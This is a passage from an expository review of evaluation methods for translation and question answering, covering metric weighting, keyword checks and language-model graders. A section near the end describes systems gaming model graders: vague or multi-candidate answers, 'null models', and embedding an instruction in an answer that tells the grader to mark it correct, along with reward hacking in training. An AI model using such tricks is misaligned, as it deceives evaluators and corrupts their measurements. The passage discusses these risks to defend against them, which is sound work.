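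The systems in the 2024 contest are better evidence. Among the weaker ones, human scores for accuracy and fluency rose together. Among the best, higher accuracy tended to go with lower fluency, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Some of this is a selection effect, because a system that another beat on both scores wouldn't be among the best. The entry from Unbabel, a translation company, is a clearer case. It led the automatic rankings, apparently because its developers had optimised it for Comet, an accuracy metric. Human raters gave it high accuracy but lower fluency, and preferred other systems overall. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which covers the next contest, warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric like Comet to choose one.

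### Test data that favour accuracy

Researchers decide which metrics to trust by checking how well each one reproduces a human ranking of systems. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that this check favours accuracy.

In five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent in 26% to 33% of all system pairs. The human ranking, which uses total penalties, placed the more accurate system higher in 86% of these pairs.

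Accuracy penalties varied more from system to system, with an average variance of 0.36 compared with 0.12 for fluency. When scores are added together, the ranking depends mostly on the score that varies more, whatever the official weights. For example, if accuracy scores range from 40 to 80 and fluency scores range from 88 to 92, an equally weighted average will rank the systems almost entirely by accuracy.

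Some of the difference comes from the raters, who may regard accuracy errors as more serious. The choice of systems also matters, because fluency has little influence when all the systems produce fluent text but differ in accuracy. To reduce this second effect, Shayegh and colleagues created artificial systems by reshuffling real translations. For each sentence, they assigned the most accurate translation to artificial system 1, the next most accurate to system 2, and so on. They built a second set by ranking the translations by fluency instead, then combined the two sets.

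The table shows how often four of the 13 metrics put pairs of systems in the same order as the human penalties, with ranks in brackets. The team trained the last three itself.

| Metric | Real systems | Invented systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 88.9% (1) | 80.5% (7) |
| AdequacyX, trained only on accuracy errors | 88.1% (4) | 84.7% (1) |
| MetricX, trained on all errors | 86.2% (7) | 83.3% (3) |
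| FluencyX, trained only on fluency errors | 69.7% (13) | 67.6% (12) |

CometKiwi, which leans heavily towards accuracy, fell from first to seventh, while the more balanced MetricX rose from seventh to third. But the new set is balanced only in a limited sense. A metric trained only on accuracy errors came first, and total penalties still favoured the more accurate system in 74% of disputed pairs. The team deliberately did not adjust the raters' preferences.

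Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, give up on finding a neutral balance, because nobody knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like. They also criticise the invented systems, whose scores vary unrealistically little from sentence to sentence. Instead, they keep the real systems, count some more heavily than others, and let the evaluator choose the balance:

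- β = variance of accuracy ÷ (variance of accuracy + variance of fluency)

A β of 0.5 means fluency and accuracy vary equally. β ranges from about 0.69 to 0.88 across the five earlier datasets. Changing β reordered the leading metrics on a Chinese-to-English dataset from 2023 but made little difference on an English-to-German one from 2024. Shayegh and Kazemi chose these two datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so we can't infer from them which is more common.

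One suggested way to choose β is to write a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, decide which is better for the intended purpose, and then adjust β until the check favours metrics that agree with those choices.

### What carries over to question answering

Here too, a score's influence on the ranking depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. If an evaluator adds fluency and accuracy scores for chatbots that all write well, accuracy will decide the ranking even at equal weights. If the fluency score really measures likeness to a reference, as WebQA's does, it may vary a great deal and influence the ranking far more than intended.

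The trade-off between accuracy and fluency carries over less well from translation to question answering. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) describes accuracy in translation as a relation between the output and its source, while fluency concerns the output alone. A translator has to convey everything in the source, including details that are awkward in the new language, but someone answering a question can choose what to say. For example, "The dome is blue" describes the mosque with complete accuracy and also reads naturally, so the answerer doesn't have to give up one for the other.

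The theorem's premise is also weaker here. How natural an English translation sounds shouldn't depend on whether the source was German or Japanese, but the natural wording of an answer does depend on the question. Flamich and colleagues accept that such a dependence might be reasonable outside translation.

Fluency and accuracy are more likely to conflict when accuracy requires several facts or careful qualifications. An ASQA answer has to cover up to six interpretations of a question, and each one makes a smooth paragraph harder to write. Nobody has measured this conflict with separate, trustworthy scores for the two qualities. Fluency and accuracy are almost perfectly correlated on the WebQA leaderboard, but that correlation is across whole systems. Lim and colleagues' results show that such a correlation can coexist with a trade-off between different answers to the same question.

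The right balance between fluency and accuracy also depends on the use. Lim and colleagues say that accuracy matters more in a legal translation, while fluency may come first in casual conversation. Similarly, accuracy presumably matters more for a medical chatbot than for a voice assistant that chats about films.

### Weights estimated from ratings of answers

Instead of choosing weights, an evaluator can estimate them from what people prefer. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, took 300 questions from ELI5 and collected four answers to each, two from Reddit users and two from ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers rated every answer on four scales:

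- Factuality, from 0 to 3
- Amount of information, from −1 (too little) to 1 (too much)
- Formality, from −1 (too casual) to 1 (too formal)
- Overall acceptability, from 0 to 3

They then fitted a linear regression that predicts acceptability from how far the other three ratings are from ideal. With *F* for factuality, *I* for information and *S* for formality, it comes to:

- Acceptability ≈ 3 − 2.048 × (3 − *F*)/3 − 0.739 × |*I*| − 0.335 × |*S*|

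(The equation in the paper seems to have factuality and formality the wrong way round. This version fits the scales.)

For example, one Reddit user's explanation of why people dislike their own recorded voice averaged 1.7 for factuality, −1.0 for information and −0.7 for formality. The formula predicts an acceptability of about 1.1, and the crowdworkers gave the answer 1.0. Kamoda and colleagues held back a fifth of the answers for testing, and on those the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.853.

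Factuality has about two thirds of the total weight, information a quarter and formality a tenth. The order is believable, but the exact weights are less certain than their three decimal places imply. ChatGPT's answers were generally more factual, more informative and closer to the ideal formality than the Reddit answers, so it is hard to separate the effects of the three qualities with a regression. Formality covers vocabulary, slang, grammar and spelling, but not whether the text flows, so it isn't the same as fluency.

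The result also differs from that of Jahan and colleagues, who found that factuality had only a moderate influence, similar to fluency's. The set-up probably explains the difference. Readers who don't check the facts can't give them much weight, but Kamoda and colleagues gave each crowdworker ten relevant web pages and asked for a factuality rating, so the crowdworkers had the facts in mind when they judged the answer overall.

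Kamoda and colleagues also replaced the crowdworkers with language models. The table shows how well different scores correlated with human acceptability ratings.

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.14 |
| Length of the answer | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, one overall rating | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, three ratings with the fitted weights | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B, one overall rating | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B, three ratings with the fitted weights | 0.74 |

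The weights hardly mattered: with equal weights, GPT-4's correlation rose by 0.01 and Llama's fell by 0.01. Kamoda and colleagues attribute the small effect to errors in the models' ratings, which were largest for factuality, and weighting factuality heavily is less useful if its score is wrong.

On two older collections of paired answers, the fitted weights picked the preferred answer 3 to 5 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Their advantage over a single overall rating was larger, at 53% against 33% on one collection and 64% against 53% on the other. But 33% is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that ties counted as errors. Three weighted ratings produce fewer ties than one rating on a four-point scale, so part of the advantage over the single rating may come from fewer ties rather than from the weights.

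### ASQA's six sources

Stelmakh and colleagues chose equal weights for ASQA's DR score in advance, then compared DR with their human judgements on 45 questions. The table shows the correlations (multiplied by 100) between automatic and human scores across the six sources of answers.

| Human judgement | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.4 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| Fluency | 76.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
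| Overall preference | 81.9 | 92.9 | 95.2 |

DR tracked overall preference slightly better than Disambig-F1 alone, which hints that adding a measure of text quality helps. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Disambig-F1 checks only facts, yet it correlated with human fluency judgements at 0.944, far better than ROUGE-L, the part of DR meant to reward good writing. Disambig-F1 can't be detecting fluency, but the sources that got more facts right also wrote better, and the human scores for accuracy and fluency had a correlation of about 0.96.

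Almost any weighting of fluency and accuracy fits the data, because there are only six sources and the two qualities rise together so closely. In the same published scores, overall preference correlates at about 0.99 with fluency and 0.95 with accuracy. The higher figure isn't proof that fluency matters more, because the judges gave their fluency and overall verdicts on the same pairs of answers, and chance differences between pairs affected both.

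To measure fluency and accuracy separately, an evaluator would need answers that have one without the other, such as correct answers rewritten clumsily and wrong answers rewritten fluently.

### Answer level and system level

All of ASQA's correlations are at the system level, meaning they compare averages for whole systems. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, worked at the answer level, counting each answer separately. They collected human ratings of 2,079 answers from seven language models, 343 of them to ASQA questions. The raters judged correctness and informativeness but not fluency, so the study doesn't show how much weight fluency should get. Its ratings do provide a second check on ASQA's metrics.

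| Metric | System level, against human accuracy | Answer level, against human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Disambig-F1 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Keyword check (STR-EM) | about 0.99 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o as grader | not tested | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o with more detailed instructions | not tested | 0.55 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because they differ in the systems, the human ratings and the type of correlation. The raters in Xian and colleagues' study also gave most answers high marks, which leaves less variation for a metric to match. Even so, a drop from 0.99 to 0.23 is too large to ignore. The simple keyword check held up better than Disambig-F1 and roughly matched GPT-4o with ordinary instructions.

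Averaging can produce a gap like this. Suppose a keyword check misjudges 30% of answers at random, whether they are right or wrong. If a share *p* of a system's answers is right, the check passes:

- 0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *p*

A system that is right 80% of the time scores 0.62 on the keyword check, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.54. That gap is large enough for the check to rank the two systems correctly nearly every time over WebQA's 7,500 test questions. But its scores for individual answers have a correlation of only about 0.37 with whether the answers are right.

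A keyword check ranks systems reliably by accuracy only if its errors are equally common for every system. Suppose the check never passes a wrong answer, but misses 30% of the right answers from a system that paraphrases freely and 10% from one that copies its sources. If the first is right 80% of the time and the second 65%, they score 0.56 and 0.585, so the less accurate system scores higher. More questions wouldn't help. Kamalloo and colleagues found this kind of error when exact match ranked InstructGPT near the bottom.

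Pooling answers from different systems can also mislead. On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, Xian and colleagues report correlations between BERTScore and human ratings of −0.10 to 0.26 for the individual models, but −0.24 in the row labelled "Average". An average can't be lower than all the values in it, so −0.24 is presumably the correlation for all the answers together. If so, this is Simpson's paradox again, probably because the models whose answers people rated higher wrote answers less similar to the references.

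The harm from scoring individual answers wrongly depends on how the score is used. Many such errors are acceptable on a leaderboard if they are random, but in training they encourage reward hacking. WebQA multiplies fluency by accuracy, so an answer that the keyword check wrongly passes adds its whole fluency score to the total.

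## Language models as graders in place of keyword lists

A keyword check for "blue" passes the answer "It is not blue", but a model grader uses the whole sentence and the question. Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp use model graders to decide whether answers are right.

### Reference-guided grading

In reference-guided grading, the grader doesn't need to know the answer, because the prompt supplies it:

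1. A program fills in a prompt with the question, the reference answer or keyword answer, and the system's answer.
2. The grader compares the two answers in the context of the question, sometimes writing out its reasoning first.
3. It returns a verdict, usually 1 or 0, and the program averages the verdicts over the test.

Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. They prompt the grader to check only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct. A match must contain at least as much information as the reference, but it can use other words or be more specific ("Labrador" for "dog"). Numbers must be within 1%.

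*CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list of rules for its benchmark of questions about photos, most of them taken with smart glasses. The grader must reject answers that express uncertainty, contradict themselves or don't address the question. The prompt also includes about 20 worked examples.

The table applies both sets of rules to answers that are hard for a keyword check. The last two columns give the verdicts the rules call for, which a real grader may not always return.

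| Answer | Reference | Keyword check | Answer matching | CRAG-MM's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not blue | blue | pass | fail | fail |
| The sky above the dome is blue | blue | pass | fail | fail |
| an automobile | a car | fail | pass | pass |
| It may be blue, but the picture is unclear | blue | pass | unclear | fail |
| It is blue, white, green, red or gold | blue | pass | unclear | fail |
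| 1960 | July 4, 1960 | fail | fail | pass |
| Jicheng (an earlier name of Beijing) | Peking | fail | fail | fail |

Both sets of rules handle negation and synonyms without an alias list. Responses that list several answers are harder to handle. The answer-matching prompt lets a response include "additional possible correct answers", so a grader might accept a list of five colours that includes blue. An evaluator can prevent this by adding a rule that conflicting alternatives count as wrong.

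The answer "Jicheng" is marked wrong in every case because the reference doesn't include it. CRAG-MM's grader is prompted to assume that the reference is always correct. Reference-guided grading therefore repeats the errors and omissions in its references.

The 1% rule suits physics problems but not dates. The years 1776 and 1783 differ by only 0.4%, so a grader that applied the rule literally would accept the wrong year for American independence.

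### EVOUNA and the graders of 2023

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, built a dataset called EVOUNA to compare automatic evaluators with people. It contains human verdicts on five systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The team tested three kinds of evaluator:

- a keyword check, which passed an answer if it contained any accepted answer
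- BERTScore, with a pass mark of 0.5
- GPT-3.5 as a reference-guided grader, answering "Yes" or "No"

The table shows how often each evaluator's verdict matched the human one on Natural Questions.

| Answers written by | Keyword check | BERTScore | GPT-3.5 | A second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 69.5% | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 83.2% | 76.8% | 83.4% | 96.6% |
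| Bing Chat | 82.3% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 95.5% |

The fifth system, FiD, gave very short answers, and GPT-3.5 was clearly the best evaluator of them, at 93.6%. On the longer answers in the table, GPT-3.5 was no better than the keyword check, and on Bing Chat's it was much worse. It marked only 54% of Bing Chat's answers as correct, which ranked Bing Chat last of the five systems, while people marked nearly 80% as correct and ranked Bing Chat second.

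Some of GPT-3.5's mistakes are hard to explain. When a question asked for the first chief minister of West Bengal, GPT-3.5 accepted the answer "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy", although the reference was "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh". Wang and colleagues suggest that the grader may have relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. The keyword check rarely made this kind of mistake, but it failed to match "8 September 2010" with "September 8, 2010".

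In 2023, then, an evaluator had little reason to replace a keyword check with a model grader, at least for questions with short answers.

### The answer-matching study

Chandak and colleagues tested newer graders two years later. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *P*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree and *m* is the average share of answers that they mark correct, then:

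- π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)
- *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose 70% of a system's answers are right and a grader passes everything. The grader agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but *m* is 0.85, *P*ₑ is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

The first test used mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check for correctness. All the methods in the table assessed the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

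| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as grader, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as grader, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as grader, with the reference | 0.98 |

Having a reference mattered far more than the grader's size. Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, did much better with a reference than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, did without one. A grader without a reference more or less has to solve the problem itself.

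The second test used questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two exam-style benchmarks, with the answer options removed. Two of the researchers independently compared about 800 responses per benchmark with the reference answers. They report that the best recent graders agreed with a person about as closely as the two people agreed with each other, and that even the small Qwen3-4B came near this level. Graders without a reference answer did worse, and for DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked right.

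These results are good evidence that current models can determine whether an answer matches a reference. The researchers kept only questions specific enough to have one correct answer, so the results don't cover every kind of question. This filtering left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, and removed many about law, history and psychology. WebQA's test questions were filtered in a similar way, so the results should apply to it fairly well.

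The choice of grader had little effect on the ranking of systems. When Chandak and colleagues switched between DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B as graders, a few systems changed rank, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

### Physicians as the standard

Medical answers are harder to grade because experts disagree about them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models fill in the single blank on each of 3,800 German medical flashcards. Ten physicians and nine model graders labelled the answers "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain".

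All ten physicians labelled the answers to 200 of the questions. The researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each grader with the majority of all ten. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which resembles Scott's π but estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label.

| Rater | Cohen's κ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 0.709 | 88.3% |
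| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% |

The best grader was about as close to the consensus as a typical physician, though its 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.75 means it could be somewhat worse or slightly better. Most of the other graders were clearly worse.

Physicians' median abstention rate also rose with question difficulty, from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained, so their verdicts did not show which answers a person should check.

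Of the five graders that had also written answers for the test, four passed their own answers more often than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Philipp and colleagues describe this as bias by the graders towards their own answers, but some of it could be general leniency. A grader that passed 10 points more of every model's answers would show a 10-point gap without favouring its own. Comparing each grader's leniency towards its own answers with its leniency towards other models' answers would separate the two. Chandak and colleagues saw no self-preference in their graders, perhaps because matching a single settled answer leaves less room for it.

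### CRAG-MM's 99.1%

Wang, Yang and colleagues report that CRAG-MM's grader, GPT-4o, is 99.1% accurate, an average of three separate accuracies. It classifies answers as accurate, incorrect or missing (such as "I don't know").

| Class | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 98.8% | 98.1% | 90.8% |
| Incorrect | 98.7% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| Missing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 68.1% precision, nearly a third of the answers the grader labelled incorrect were not incorrect. Accuracy for that class can still be 98.7% because it also counts every answer the grader rightly left out.

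The table also lets us estimate how common each class was. If a share *i* of the answers was truly incorrect, the grader missed 0.083*i* and wrongly added about 0.43*i* from other classes. Together these errors make up 1.3% of all answers, so *i* is about 2.5%. The same calculation gives about 11% for accurate answers, which leaves about 86% in the missing class.

Most of the test therefore consisted of recognising that a system had not answered. The grader made all its errors on the remaining 14%, where its accuracy was about 91%, which is still respectable but well below 99.1%.

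The errors also count double in CRAG-MM's main score, which gives 1 for an accurate answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. A system that gets 50% of questions right and 30% wrong, and declines the rest, has a true score of 20. With the error rates in the table, the grader would give it about 16.

### Checking answers claim by claim

A single verdict is enough for a one-word answer like "blue", but not for a paragraph that gets two facts right and one wrong. Claim-level checking splits the text into short statements and tests each one, much as a keyword check tests for several keywords. Claim recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports, and claim precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports.

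Suppose a reference gives July 2, 1776 as the date the US declared independence and September 3, 1783 as the date of the peace treaty that followed. An answer that swaps the two dates still contains both keywords, so it gets full marks on STR-EM, the keyword check in ASQA. Its claim recall is zero because it gives the wrong date for both events.

The ELI5 questions in ALCE have no keyword answers, so Gao and colleagues use claim recall instead. InstructGPT writes three claims based on the reference answer, and TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, tests whether the system's answer supports each claim. The score is the fraction of claims supported, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An answer that explains the subject well but makes different points from the reference can get 0, which is a serious drawback for open-ended "why" and "how"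 questions.

*MM-BizRAG* (Bhathena, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) describes FastRAGEval, in which a language model lists the facts in both answers, checks each list against the other, and returns precision, recall and F1, all in one request. An earlier tool, RAGChecker, needs two requests, and any mistake in the first carries over into the second.

Two people rated 200 answers as incorrect, partially correct or completely correct. FastRAGEval's recall had a correlation of 0.808 with their ratings, compared with 0.748 for RAGChecker. However, three different correlation coefficients were all exactly 0.808 for FastRAGEval, which happens when both sets of scores take only two values. The test therefore may not measure how well the tool gives partial credit.

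The choice of grading tool also affects how large the differences between systems appear. On questions about slides, one version of MM-BizRAG scored 13.9 points higher than ColPali under RAGChecker but only 6.3 points higher under FastRAGEval.

Precision also needs some care because FastRAGEval counts a fact as unsupported if the reference doesn't contain it, even if the fact is true. An answer that adds the mosque's construction date would lose precision, even though a reader might welcome the information.

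### Graders that lean towards one verdict

Some graders give nearly every answer the same verdict. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) had six models grade the same set of Qwen3-32B's answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Grader | Share marked right |
|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained specifically for grading | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% |
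| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 93.9% |

The researchers then checked samples of 100 verdicts by hand. Qwen3-32B had rejected 43 of 51 correct answers, and R1-Llama-8B, grading its own answers, had accepted 64 of 70 wrong ones.

A bias like this hides differences between systems. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 91% of wrong ones. A system that is right 30% of the time scores about 94%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores about 96%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to less than three.

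These results seem to contradict those of Chandak and colleagues, who found even smaller Qwen3 models reliable, but the prompts were different. Jo and colleagues used a long prompt with three possible verdicts, and Qwen3-14B handled it far better than the larger Qwen3-32B. The failures may therefore come from how a particular model responds to a particular prompt rather than from an inability to compare two answers. An evaluator can catch such failures with little work by hand-marking a sample with plenty of right and wrong answers and calculating the grader's error rate separately for the right answers and the wrong ones.

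### Answers that exploit the grader

A system might also get credit without giving a proper answer, for example by answering vaguely or listing several candidates. Chandak and colleagues mention both tricks but didn't test them. They also cite work on "null models", whose output doesn't depend on the question but which still achieved high win rates on benchmarks with model graders. Those graders compared answers with each other instead of with a reference, so the same trick may work less well against answer matching.

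Text in an answer can interfere with grading, even by accident. Bing Chat often ended its answers by asking whether the user wanted to know more. EVOUNA removed these questions because GPT-3.5 might have replied to them instead of giving a verdict. A developer who wanted to cheat could have a system add an instruction to mark its answer correct.

Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching, so that a system that does well only with the model grader looks suspicious. A keyword check can serve the same purpose in WebQA. It makes its own errors, but an instruction in an answer meant for a language model doesn't affect a string search.

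Exploitation is a bigger concern when the grader's scores are used as a training reward. Experiments in *R1-Searcher* and *MaskSearch* showed that strict rules for checking answers reject too many right ones, while loose rules encourage padded answers. A model grader accepts more wordings but may also accept responses that no written rule would.

On the mathematics problems, the two kinds of verifier almost always agreed. For a system that is right about half the time, a π of 0.97 means that the verifiers disagree on roughly 1.5% of answers. That would hardly matter on a leaderboard, but a model in training could learn to exploit the difference, so agreement on ordinary answers doesn't establish that a grader is safe to use as a reward. A rule is the safer choice when it can determine whether an answer is correct, as it can for most numerical answers.

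### Cost and changing models

Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than a multiple-choice test, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader. The systems wrote longer responses when given options, and the extra words cost more than the grading. But a keyword check costs almost nothing, so replacing it with a grader always adds expense. WebQA requires 7,500 grading requests for each system tested, and training can require far more.

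Language models used as graders also change over time. The EVOUNA paper notes that OpenAI updates its models frequently, so nobody can fully reproduce the 2023 results. If a benchmark's grader becomes more lenient, new systems will seem better than old ones that gave equally good answers. Evaluators can avoid this by using a fixed copy of a model with downloadable weights, or by saving all the old answers and regrading them. A keyword check gives an answer the same score every time, as long as the code and the keyword list stay the same.

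### Keyword checks first, graders for the rest

Keyword checks err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, had four language models answer questions from five datasets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Of 7,500 answers, a search for the accepted answer passed only 11 that were wrong. An evaluator can therefore accept the answers that match and send only the rest to a model to grade.

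Rahnamoun and Shamsfard (2025), in *Multi-Layered Evaluation Using a Fusion of Metrics and LLMs as Judges*, tested a design of this kind on answers from EVOUNA:

1. A reading model extracts a short answer from the system's sentence. From "Taron Egerton plays the voice of Johnny in Sing", it takes "Taron Egerton".
2. If the short answer matches the reference under exact match or BLEU, the program accepts it.
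3. Three other metrics or graders vote on each remaining answer.

The second step settled 40% of the answers from Natural Questions, with 99% accuracy, and 66% of those from TriviaQA, with no errors. The table shows how often the final verdicts matched human ones.

| Method, applied to the extracted answers | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 80% | 90% |
| Layers with string-overlap metrics only | 81% | 92% |
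| GPT-4o alone | 83% | 96% |
| Layers with token recall, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o voting | 87% | 97% |

String matching without a model grader did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. This result applies to questions whose answers are names, dates and similar short phrases, and to systems whose right answers contain the stored wording. Rahnamoun and Shamsfard point out that most right answers in their data contained that wording, and that extraction may not help when an answer doesn't. For example, it wouldn't help if the keyword answer is "yes" and the system answers "Both museums keep them behind a rail".

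The study may also overstate the benefit of extraction. Extraction raised the accuracy of token recall on TriviaQA from 59% to 93%. But in EVOUNA, the source of the answers, a simple search for any accepted answer had already matched human verdicts about 90% of the time without extraction.

Jo and colleagues have the system extract its own final answer instead of using a separate model to read the response. They give the system its response followed by "Answer:", then apply string matching to the short reply. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B scored 55.3% with this method and 42.7% when fixed rules extracted the answer. Because string matching decides whether the answer is right, a language model's bias towards one verdict can't affect the grading.

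### A third grader for disagreements

Badshah and Sajjad use two graders, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and add a third, GPT-3.5, only when the first two disagree. The table shows agreement (Cohen's κ) with the majority verdict of three human raters on answers written by Llama 3.1 70B.

| Dataset | Keyword check | Mistral | Llama | GPT-3.5 | Two graders, third if needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
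| AmbigQA | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The figures for TriviaQA are low partly because nearly all the answers were right, which makes κ drop sharply with each error.

Asking a third grader only when the first two disagree saves requests and always gives the same verdict as a vote among all three, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If each grader is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 18% of answers, so an answer needs 2.18 verdicts on average instead of 3. The final verdict is right 97.2% of the time.

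Real graders often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of combining them. When the first two graders make the same mistake, the answer never goes to the third. In the German clinical study, the best combination of five graders had a κ of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though Philipp and colleagues picked the combination using the same 200 questions. The other graders were weaker than Gemini 3 Flash, and some of the remaining disagreement was probably over answers that the physicians also disagreed about.
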